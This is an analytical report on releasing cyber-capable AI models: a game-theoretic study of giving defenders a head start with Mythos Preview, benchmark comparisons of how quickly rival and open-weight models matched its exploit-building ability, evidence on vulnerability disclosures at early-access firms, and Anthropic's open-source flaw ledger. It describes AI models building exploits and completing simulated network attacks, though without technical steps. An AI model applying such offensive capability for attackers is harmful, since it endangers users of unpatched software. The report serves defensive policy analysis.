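Giving both sides the new model saves the defender six rounds, but it also halves the attacker's time. The defender becomes less likely to win the race, partly because the shipping round takes as long as before. If only the defender has the new model, the defender is slightly faster on average, but the attacker still finishes first in 44% of races.

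The example ends when the patch ships, so it ignores the weeks users take to install it and the possibility that the attacker will use the patch to work out the flaw. It covers a single flaw and gives every step the same chance of success. In the example, the attacker never gets the new model and the developer loses nothing by waiting, so it cannot show how long the head start should be.

### Solving the full game

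When software has several flaws, each side has to choose what to work on. A defender might test a patch for one flaw or look for another, and the better choice depends on what the attacker is doing at the same time.

Landolt and colleagues solve the game by backward induction, starting with the last of 48 rounds, after which no more damage can happen. For every possible position, meaning how far each side has got with each flaw and when any patch shipped, they list every pair of moves and the expected damage from each pair. They then find the defender's best plan against an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible. Either side may do best by choosing its move at random, with the right odds. The solution gives each position a value, which they use to solve the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

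They repeat the whole calculation for every possible waiting period and for withholding the model from both sides. The developer then picks the schedule with the highest payoff:

developer's payoff = defender's welfare − cost of delay per round × rounds the attacker waits

The defender's welfare is a negative number made up of the expected damage and a small penalty for each action the defender takes. The researchers limited the game to three flaws because the number of possible positions grows so fast as flaws are added.

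### Results for Mythos Preview

Nobody has measured how likely an AI model is to find or patch a flaw in a given week, so Landolt and colleagues had a language model estimate it. They set up a panel of five simulated experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The panel read benchmark results and system cards, and estimated the five success rates for five models, three of which appear here:

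| | Find a flaw | Build an exploit | Work back from a patch | Write a patch | Test a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Mythos Preview | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Adding up 1/*p* for each step gives the average number of rounds each side needs. With GPT-4o on both sides, the defender would need about 35 rounds to ship a patch and the attacker 39 to build an exploit. With Opus 4.6, the defender would need about 13 and the attacker 12, and with Mythos Preview, 10 and 7. By these estimates, the attacker's lead is recent, although the paper treats it as built in because the defender's path is longer. With GPT-4o, the attacker's lower success rate at building exploits more than offset the defender's longer path. That rate has since risen more than sixfold, while the rates for writing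 and testing patches have roughly tripled. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the defender is ahead again, needing 10 rounds to the attacker's 12.

The results of the full game are similar. When both sides always had the same model, replacing GPT-4o with Mythos Preview raised attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 per round. The defender's welfare hardly changed, going from −13.79 to −13.22, where −1 is roughly one round of full damage. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had Opus 4.6, welfare rose to −9.47 and attacks fell to 0.26 per round. Withholding the model from everyone does not give the defender this advantage over the attacker, because the defender is left with the old model too.

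For the release of Mythos Preview, the model's best head start was 24 rounds, or about 168 days, with two flaws, and 12 rounds with only one. The 24-round head start would have lasted from the announcement on 7 April until 22 September. Compared with an immediate public release, it improved the defender's welfare by 3.48 and reduced attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per round.

These lengths depend on the cost of delay. There was no public data on that cost, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and settled on 0.05 per round, a twentieth of the damage from one unhindered attack. A higher cost shortens the best head start, and a high enough cost can eliminate it. They say the calculation identifies a good strategy, not a precise duration.

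The conclusion that defenders should get some head start is more robust than the specific figure of 168 days. The researchers redrew the estimated rates 150 times for each of four successive model releases, based on the spread of opinion within the panel. Giving the defender the model first was best in 95% of the draws for Mythos Preview and in 80% to 87% for the earlier releases.

Of the rates tested in the model, those for patch testing and patch writing matter most, because the defender has more steps to get through than the attacker. The attacker's skill at working back from a patch matters least. Faster installation would also help. If everyone installed patches in a little over two weeks instead of nine, attackers would hardly ever work back from them.

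### What the game leaves out

In the game, the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got with each flaw, whereas real defenders often find out only when an attack happens. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that seeing this much makes the defender too strong, but argue that the benefit of a head start comes from the difference in ability, not from what the defender can see. That is plausible, but they did not solve a version with hidden moves, and the size of the benefit could be quite different there.

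The attacker in the model is also simpler than real ones. It tries only to cause as much damage as possible, and it can attack only through a flaw in the code. A real spy might use an exploit once and then keep quiet, and criminals can switch to other methods if exploits become scarce. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which attackers got in through a software vulnerability in 20% of breaches and through misused login details in 22%. A drop in attacks in the game therefore doesn't imply an equal drop in break-ins overall.

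Treating all defenders as one player is a more serious simplification, because the game then cannot show which defenders fall behind. Organisations outside Project Glasswing had to search their own code with weaker models, and the difference can be large. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that firms with early access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it.

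The single defender also has an easy job. It has at most three flaws to deal with, and every flaw it finds is real, so it never spends a week on a false alarm. By comparison, Anthropic had found thousands of flaws by April. Going from one flaw to two doubled the best head start, which suggests that a backlog matters a lot, but results for two flaws cannot be reliably extrapolated to thousands.

Users in the model also patch too quickly. The nine-week figure is based on an industry average of about 63 days to fix a flaw. Landolt and colleagues treat this average as the time by which everyone has the patch, but many systems must take longer, and large organisations can need more than six months.

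The five simulated experts that estimated the success rates all run on GPT-5.1, so they probably share many of its errors. The 150 draws reflect only how much the five disagreed with one another and do not account for errors they share. If GPT-5.1 overestimates how well AI can test patches, one of the two rates that matter most will be too high in nearly all the draws.

In the game, the new model also never leaks, and the attacker gets it on the date the developer chose. In reality, unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. The game therefore cannot be used to weigh the benefit of adding partners against the greater risk of a leak.

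The game assumes that the developer cares about the defender's losses as much as its own costs. A real company bears the full cost of lost sales but only a small part of the damage from attacks, so it might end the head start too early. Landolt and colleagues recognise this problem and leave it for future work, along with safeguards and competition between developers. Safeguards became important only nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when it began selling Fable 5 to the public with classifiers in front of it. An attacker who could get past the classifiers no longer had to wait. The game doesn't cover this kind of release because it allows only full access or none.

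The missing competitors may matter most, because in the game one developer alone decides when attackers catch up.

### How soon rivals caught up

In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have comparable models in 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Several groups have since measured how far behind the other companies are.

The clearest measure of how well models build exploits is ExploitBench, a test developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the share of 16 signs of success that it achieves, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code. The best models were already close to the maximum score on older tests, according to Epoch AI, so those tests didn't show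 the differences between them.

In July CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published scores for models tested with their developers' outer safeguards switched off. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives Mythos Preview 57.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7%, and GLM-5.2, then probably the best open-weight model, 21.4%. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was larger than these scores suggest, because models earn points for partial exploits. In separate results reported by The Decoder, Mythos Preview could run arbitrary code on 21 of the 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 on two.

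OpenAI's next model almost closed that gap. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* quotes OpenAI's own ExploitBench results, in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5%, Mythos Preview 74.2% and Mythos 5 78%. Mythos Preview scored much higher here than in the government's test, so scores are comparable only within one set of results. The US government approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July, three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 had safeguards, so its launch did not yet give every attacker the same ability.

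Open-weight models lack that protection, since users can remove any safeguards built into them. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older American ones. Its paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts them 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

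The lag depended on the kind of task. On 70 short exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network, but a full run cost about $1.19, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for either Opus model. Low prices matter because an attacker can make up for a low success rate with more attempts. AISI thought its tests slightly underestimated the open models because it had not tried to maximize their performance.

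But a model that matched one from February could still fall short of Mythos Preview. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released later in July, averaged 17 of the 32 steps on the company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models averaged 20. The security firm Irregular had similar results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, where Kimi K3 was much steadier than GLM-5.2 on long tasks but had no confirmed successes on the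 hardest set.

### Smaller and open models at finding flaws

Rivals seem to have been closer to matching the model at finding flaws than at exploiting them. AISLE's claim about small open models is only weak evidence for this, because recognising a flaw someone has already found is easier than searching a whole program for it.

A test by the security company Semgrep is closer to a real search, though it did not include Mythos. It covered a common website flaw that lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. Two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep's own system, built for this kind of search, scored 53% to 61%. At least for this kind of flaw, the tools around the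 model seem to matter more than which of these models is used.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in source code and confirming them by triggering errors. Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Both scores are Z.ai's own results, reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and they are so close that the test can no longer distinguish the leading models. Epoch AI's broader index shows a clearer gap. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. But GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own test on browser flaws.

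Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cyber risk, so at least one rival has also staggered a release.

### The newest comparison

On 8 December 2026 AISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had become available in November. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it is the first open-weight model to reach Claude Mythos 5's level on AISI's simulated networks. AISI tested it on three new networks with stronger defences than the older ones, including real-time antivirus software.

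Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on one network in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version, and neither model completed the hardest network. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin (2026) in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

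Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted partners in June, so an open-weight model matched it on these networks after about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. Defenders with the newest closed models are still ahead, because Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's best model. But anyone can now download roughly the ability that in June Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell without safeguards. The game covers only one release, whereas real defenders face a series of them.

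The head start over open-weight models lasted about seven months on this kind of task, measured from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April. That is somewhat longer than the 168 days from the game, but seven months may be an overestimate, since GLM-5.3 came close on browser exploits earlier and OpenAI had a comparable closed model by July. The head start also has to cover the time users take to install patches. Even if that takes only nine weeks, the game's optimistic figure, software makers had to ship their fixes by about September for all their users to be protected before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

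## What changed at the firms that got early access

Early access to Mythos Preview helped only if firms used it to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have reached first. Outsiders can check part of this in public records. A CVE entry gives the affected product, the publication date and often the finder, and separate catalogues list the flaws that attackers are known to have used. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, combined these records for all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026 and compared firms with and without the model.

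### The comparison

The group with access consists of 13 firms: the twelve launch partners and IBM, which announced on 19 May that it had joined. Because AI tools were improving for everyone, Mosk compares the growth in these firms' output after April with the growth at firms without the model over the same months. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

Suppose a firm with access goes from 30 published flaws a month to 90, while a firm without it goes from 10 to 15. The second firm's count rose by half. The same increase would have taken the first firm's count to 45. It reached 90, so the method estimates that access doubled the count.

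The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Since September 2025 Anthropic has barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from all its models, so none of them could join at any point. Nine Russian firms, which Anthropic also bars, are an extra check, but they account for only ten vulnerabilities in the year around the launch. A separate comparison uses 26 large firms from other countries, such as Oracle, Intel and Goldman Sachs. It stops in May 2026 because Anthropic admitted about 150 organisations in June without naming them, and some of the 26 might have been included.

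This comparison is valid only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without Project Glasswing. Nobody can observe that directly, but the two groups did not diverge significantly in the months before the partners got the model. Mosk also found no effect when testing a false launch date one year earlier, and leaving out any one of the 13 firms did not change the result much.

China's disclosure rules could still have distorted the comparison. Since 2021, companies there have had to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. If officials had tightened these rules after April, Chinese counts would have fallen and the partners' growth would have looked larger than it was. Mosk found no sign of this. After the launch, Chinese companies published 62 flaws a month in their own products, up from 46, and more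 independent researchers got credit for flaws in Chinese products. But outsiders could not tell if the authorities had kept some flaws out of every public database.

### More flaws, most of them after June

The firms with access increased their disclosures by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. They had been publishing an average of 29 flaws a month each, and the estimated increase is about 36 more a month per firm.

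This figure averages percentage growth across firms, so CrowdStrike, which publishes almost nothing, counts as much as Google. The raw monthly averages in Mosk's data are much more uneven:

| | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Microsoft | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| IBM | 48 | 49 | 244 |
| Apple | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Linux Foundation | 9 | 13 | 10 |
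| Oracle (not a launch partner) | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Intel (not a launch partner) | 26 | 13 | 18 |
| Huawei (barred) | 19 | 16 | 12 |

Oracle grew faster than any of the partners in the table. It may have received Mythos Preview in June, or it may have achieved this growth with other models. Either way, its growth after June is hard to attribute to the April programme.

Chinese firms could not use other leading American models either, so the 120% increase partly reflects access to those models. Mosk's estimate of the increase linked to Mythos Preview drops to about 63% after allowing for a separate change from February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public.

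Comparing the partners with the 26 large firms outside China gives a better estimate of what Mythos Preview itself added, because most of those firms could buy the same public models as the partners. Relative to those firms, the partners' disclosures rose by about 40%. That increase is just within the usual threshold for statistical significance in one of Mosk's tests and just outside it in another. The estimate also covers only the first two months of access, when the gap with the Chinese firms was smaller too. So the partners probably got some extra benefit from the restricted model, but the "more than doubled" figure compares them with firms that had much weaker tools.

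Flaws with a high potential impact rose by about 150%, or 23 more per firm per month, although "high impact" here means only above the median of all recorded flaws. Flaws that an attacker can use over the internet without an account roughly doubled. Flaws such as missing permission checks, which take some understanding of what the software is supposed to do, rose about as much as memory errors like the one in the photo viewer, which a model can confirm by crashing the program.

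The dates suggest that the partners were not just clearing out flaws they had known about for months. A software maker usually reserves a CVE identifier when it accepts a report or confirms a flaw, and the median time from reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22. Flaws that had waited more than three months did not become more common. This evidence is not conclusive, because a firm that finds a flaw itself may reserve the identifier only once the fix is ready.

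The number of flaws credited to the firms' own teams rose from about 4 a month to 32, which is the most direct evidence that the model helped. But outsiders' reports also tripled, from 18 to 54 per firm per month. Individuals with no listed employer account for about 22 of the roughly 86 additional flaws in the raw counts, and Mosk notes that independent researchers did not have Mythos Preview. So a good part of the rise seems to come from people searching famous products with tools that anyone could buy.

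None of these figures measures how many flaws are left. A firm that publishes twice as many flaws as before might have found nearly all of them, or it might have only just started.

### Epoch AI's count

Epoch AI (2026) counted high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 notable organisations. Before the announcement of Mythos Preview, the most they had published in a month was about 490. They published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

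The 21 include several Glasswing partners, but also Oracle, Adobe, Samsung and others that were not in the launch group. There is no comparison group, so the count shows how large the rise was but not how much of it came from early access. Epoch AI cautions that some of the rise may come from greater interest in looking for bugs. That caution applies to the partners too, because they received a new model, free credits to run it and a very public reason to search at the same time. No study has separated these effects.

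Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* objects to counts based on a selected set of organisations. The security firm examined the 100 organisations that publish the most CVE entries and found that only 24 had recently begun publishing faster, while others had held steady or slowed down. It notes that people decide whether a flaw gets an entry, so the count depends on how much time they have. A model could find thousands of flaws without changing the public total.

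That analysis dates from about June, when Mythos was suspended, and the total has risen since. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 2,926 high- and critical-severity entries from all organisations in March, 5,421 in July and 7,995 in November. The 21 notable organisations accounted for roughly four fifths of the increase up to July, so Empirical Security was right that the early growth was concentrated. Entries kept increasing after July, when the public could buy Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so restricted access can explain less and less of the growth.

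### Did fixing keep up?

More reports could have overwhelmed the people who fix software. To check, Mosk used flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported to software makers, because its records give the dates of both the report and the fix. The partners did not become slower at fixing flaws relative to other makers, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors, who pass fixes on to their own users, still took a median of one day to ship a fix for a partner's flaw.

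Both measures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed and published yet, so they would miss a backlog. Anthropic reported in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra publications a month across the 13 firms. The 10,000 came from a larger group of partners, but the difference is big enough to suggest that many flaws were waiting for a fix. The 13 firms are among the richest software makers, and open-source projects with unpaid maintainers have been much slower to fix flaws.

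The records show when a maker shipped a patch but not whether anyone installed it. The study therefore measures how much repair work the firms did, and their customers' security may have improved much less.

### Attacks on the partners' flaws

Before the launch, attackers used about 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. Relative to the Chinese firms, that share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds. This matters because publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, so twice as many disclosures could have led to many more attacks. Most of the fall was in zero-day attacks, in which attackers are already using a flaw on the day it is published. The share of flaws attacked this way had been about 1.2%, and it fell by about 70%.

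Both before and after the launch, however, the partners published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers had already used or went on to use within three months.

The share of published flaws that attackers use can fall without anyone being safer. At the averages before the launch, the 13 firms together published about 380 flaws a month, and attackers used about five of them, or about 1.3%, within a month. If the estimated 470 extra flaws were added and attackers ignored all of them, the share would fall to about 0.6%, but attackers would have as many usable flaws as before. A fall in the number of flaws used would have been much stronger evidence of improved safety, because it would have meant that attackers had lost some of the flaws they relied on.

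Mosk interprets the result similarly, attributing the lower share to dilution and calling the decline "suggestive rather than established". Many zero-days become public because somebody notices an attack, but when a model finds a flaw by reading code, no attack is involved. Adding many flaws found this way lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

The partners may still have fixed flaws that attackers would have found next year. That benefit would take time to appear, because before the launch attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The partners also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop over six months could look like chance. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate rise or fall.

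The study provides better evidence on whether so many disclosures would help attackers. The extra flaws scored as high as the earlier ones on a system that predicts how likely attackers are to use a flaw. Public exploit code kept pace with the disclosures, and the number of partners' flaws with published exploit code rose by about two thirds compared with the large firms outside China. Attackers had more material to work with but did not visibly use more of it. Mosk suggests that they have limited capacity and choose the most promising flaws. If so, the protection may not last, because a model that builds exploits with little effort would give attackers more capacity.

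The Chinese firms are a poor comparison group for attacks. Attackers eventually use a similar share of the flaws in Chinese firms' and partners' products, but the first evidence of an attack appears a median of 175 days after publication for the Chinese firms and on the same day for the partners. In the main sample, attacks within three months of publication were recorded for only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws, against 59 of the partners'. The comparison with large firms outside China is therefore more reliable. In that comparison, the share of partners' flaws that attackers used within three months fell by about two thirds, but the fall in the share used within one month was not significant.

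Exploitation has also stayed fairly flat across the software industry. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted about 200 flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication in the first half of the year, in line with 2024 and 2025, although new CVE entries had grown by 45% in six months. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws known to have been found with AI, about the same rate as for all flaws. They had used one of the 126 CVEs that Garrity traced to Anthropic's findings.

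Garrity works for VulnCheck, whose catalogue of exploited flaws is one of the two Mosk used, so the two studies agree partly because they share data. The security firm Rapid7 reports a similar pattern for the second quarter of 2026. High- and critical-severity entries doubled from a year earlier to 8,539, while newly exploited flaws stayed at about 40.

But Garrity also reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Attackers were using flaws sooner, which leaves users less time to install a patch, but they were not using many more of them. All of these figures come from a period when few attackers could have had a model as good as Mythos Preview.

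### Researchers outside the firms

Large software makers have long relied on bug bounty hunters and other outsiders to find flaws in their products. After April, these researchers were competing with internal teams that had a much better model.

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who had at least one credited find in 2024, and calculated what share of each one's finds that year was in the partners' code. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than predicted from researchers who had not worked on it. Such a researcher also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other firms outside China. The chance of reporting any flaw in a given month did not change, so these researchers seem to have switched to other code rather than stopped looking for flaws.

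The percentages are large because most researchers report very few flaws. For those who had worked mostly on the partners' products, the decline means about one fewer flaw found in those products every two years. Before the launch, they had found about one flaw every four years in other firms' code, so even two and a half times that rate is less than one a year.

The 57% also reflects a shift among outside researchers. Outsiders' reports to the partners tripled overall, and most of the increase came from people with no credited finds in 2024. Experienced specialists may have faced more competition both from the firms' own teams using Mythos Preview and from newcomers using public models.

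Mythos Preview may also not have caused the move. The specialists were already finding gradually fewer flaws in the partners' code during 2025. Google, the partner with the most new flaws, also changed its rewards for Chrome bugs in the spring, and SecurityWeek noted that individual payouts might drop. A researcher could have left Chrome for that reason alone. The study counts credited flaws, not income, so it does not show whether people who kept working also kept earning.

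Mosk argues that researchers moved because of the model, so some of its benefit reached software it had never searched. If so, restricted access had a useful side effect, since smaller companies outside the programme would get more attention from people who used to study Google or Microsoft, though they would also have more reports to deal with.

### Firms in other countries

All 13 firms are American. Mosk compares the arrangement to an export control imposed by a company, since Anthropic's rules on ownership and region determined whose software got the best search. Disclosures by all Chinese firms rose from about 157 a month in the six months before the launch to 193 a month in the six months after, while the partners' disclosures roughly quadrupled.

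Chinese firms could still use domestic models. Anthropic had already excluded these firms before Mythos Preview, so the exclusion was not specific to that model.

China's disclosure rules make the exclusion of Chinese companies easier to defend. A Chinese company that found a serious flaw in its own product with Mythos Preview would have had two days to tell the government, probably long before it had a patch. The rules also restrict sharing details of a flaw with organisations abroad, which would have made it hard for a Chinese partner to join a joint effort.

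The flaws in Chinese products that attackers use are mostly in routers and cameras, which attackers take over in large numbers and combine into networks for further attacks. Many of these devices are in homes and offices outside China, and the networks can be used to attack anyone. If a model could have found these flaws early, keeping it from the manufacturers harms Americans and Europeans as well as people in China.

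The study offers much less evidence about firms in Europe, Japan or India. Only a few of the 26 companies in the group are from outside the United States, and the comparison ends just as Anthropic admitted organisations from more than 15 countries. A European software maker that had to wait until June lost two months of access. One that was never admitted had to rely on public models, as did many American companies.

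How long the gap with China lasts depends on Chinese developers. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most assessments put China within a year of having similar models, if it does not have them already. The main comparison in Mosk's study ends in September, before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November. Huawei or Tenda can now use that model to search their own code. The partners had months to work on their flaws before attackers could download anything comparable, but the Chinese firms got the model at the same time as any potential attackers.

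## From finding to fix: Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws

While the partner firms searched their own code, Anthropic scanned open-source software that much of the internet depends on. By May 2026 it had run Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and on 22 May it began publishing figures on what had happened to the findings.

A dashboard shows the figures and a ledger with one line per finding. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing*, on the German site KIberblick, that these leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Outsiders can therefore measure only the open-source part of the project this way.

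### From candidate to patch

A flaw starts as a candidate, which nobody has checked yet. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 37,966 candidates that Mythos Preview and other Claude models found between November 2025 and 2 November 2026.

One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem. The firms give priority to candidates that look serious. If the flaw is real, the firm rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, a sixth of the total, and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2%.

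Only 1,862 findings had gone through this review and on to a maintainer. Some of the other confirmed flaws were already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet had the capacity to report many real ones. It had also sent maintainers 3,225 findings without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every finding. In total, it had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects.

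Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports and released patches for 629. They also decide whether to publish a security advisory. Anthropic publishes its own account of a flaw once the disclosure period ends.

One flaw that got through all these stages was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity and run a fake bank site that looked genuine. The maintainers patched wolfSSL, but device makers still have to include the new version in their own updates, a step that Anthropic's count of patches does not cover.

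### The deadlines

Anthropic's disclosure policy sets how long a reported flaw stays secret. In Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, the company shortened most of the deadlines for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027:

| | Old policy | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a critical or high-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
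| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Waiting after a patch before giving full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Contacting an outside coordinator if the maintainer does not reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Publishing a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic says it is seeing different people find the same flaw more often, so it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for 90 days. It also argues that models can now help write the fixes.

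Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows some flexibility in the deadlines. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's view of how severe a flaw is, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high would presumably get 45 days instead of 30. The company will also agree on separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as in critical infrastructure, and for flaws in the specification of an internet protocol.

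Anthropic has not kept strictly to the old deadline. In November it was still holding back reports on some serious flaws after more than 90 days, and it gave the maintainers another 30. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, observes that these flaws had outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. A shorter deadline may push companies to hurry, but an unpaid maintainer with a full inbox may not be able to. In that case, the shorter deadline mainly means that more flaws become public before anyone has fixed them.

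### Proving a finding without revealing it

While a flaw is still secret, Anthropic lists it in the ledger as a hash, the kind of fingerprint it used in April for its first findings. To make the hash, Anthropic writes up the finding in a fixed format, with the project's name, the flaw's location, a description and the steps to reproduce it. A public formula called SHA-3-512 turns this document into 128 characters. The hash keeps the document secret but lets people check later that nobody has changed it.

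The newest entry on 2 November showed a hash beginning 7a7d464d009b, a date and the word "pre-disclosure", which means Anthropic had not yet told the maintainer. After Anthropic sends the report, the entry also shows Claude's and the security firm's assessments of the flaw's severity. The project's name and the original document appear only when the disclosure period ends, and anyone can then check the document against the hash.

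A match shows only that Anthropic had written that description of the flaw, not that the flaw is real or serious. The dates are less reliable than the hashes because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated the hash or put it in the ledger. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, and the first update came about three months after the launch. An outsider can be sure only that Anthropic had the document by the time the hash appeared online.

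Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, gives users more warning than Anthropic's ledger does. Since July 2025 it has named the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw, according to Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025). It still keeps the technical details secret for up to 90 days, or 30 days longer if the maker fixes the flaw in time. Users of a program in Anthropic's ledger cannot tell that it is listed until the disclosure period ends.

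### What the numbers count

The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), they fall into five groups:

| Status | Entries | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 4,866 | Anthropic has told the maintainer but has not marked the flaw as fixed |
| Duplicate | 1,654 | The same flaw as another of Anthropic's findings |
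| Withdrawn | 419 | Anthropic retracted the finding, learned that the flaw was already known, or replaced the entry |
| Fixed | 217 | Anthropic has marked the flaw as fixed |
| Pre-disclosure | 193 | Anthropic has not yet told the maintainer |

"Disclosed" here means disclosed to the maintainer, not to the public. Most of the 7,349 entries are public only as hashes.

The ledger has 217 entries marked as fixed, while the dashboard lists 629 patches. Cornelißen treats the 217 as a subset of the 629, which includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. Anthropic waits for weeks after a patch before revealing the details and may not update the entry until then, which could explain some of the gap. The larger number is the better measure of patching. It is 12% of the reports and under 2% of the candidates, but many of the reports were recent and some of the candidates will turn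 out not to be flaws.

Anthropic announced in October that its partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News. The figure comes from a survey of only some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the project's true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders cannot check the figure because the partners' findings are not in the ledger. It also cannot be added to the 37,966 candidates, because the partners' flaws have been verified in some way and most of the candidates have not.

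### VulnCheck's criticism

The most persistent outside reviewer of these figures is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck. In his November review, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he calls the small number of fixes "a staggering failure". VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Cornelißen notes that the review ends by advertising the firm's products. Cornelißen is not neutral either, since he runs a competing scanning service, but both worked mainly from figures anyone can look up.

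Garrity counts 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, while Anthropic added almost 12,000 candidates. The dashboard gives a better picture of the fixes. Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that it showed 421 patches in September. Maintainers had released about 208 more by November, so fixing had not stalled. But about 4,460 reported flaws still had no known patch, and at that pace, patching them all would take more than three years, even if Anthropic reported no new ones. Some of those reports are probably wrong or too minor to act on, and Anthropic may have missed some patches, so the real backlog should be smaller.

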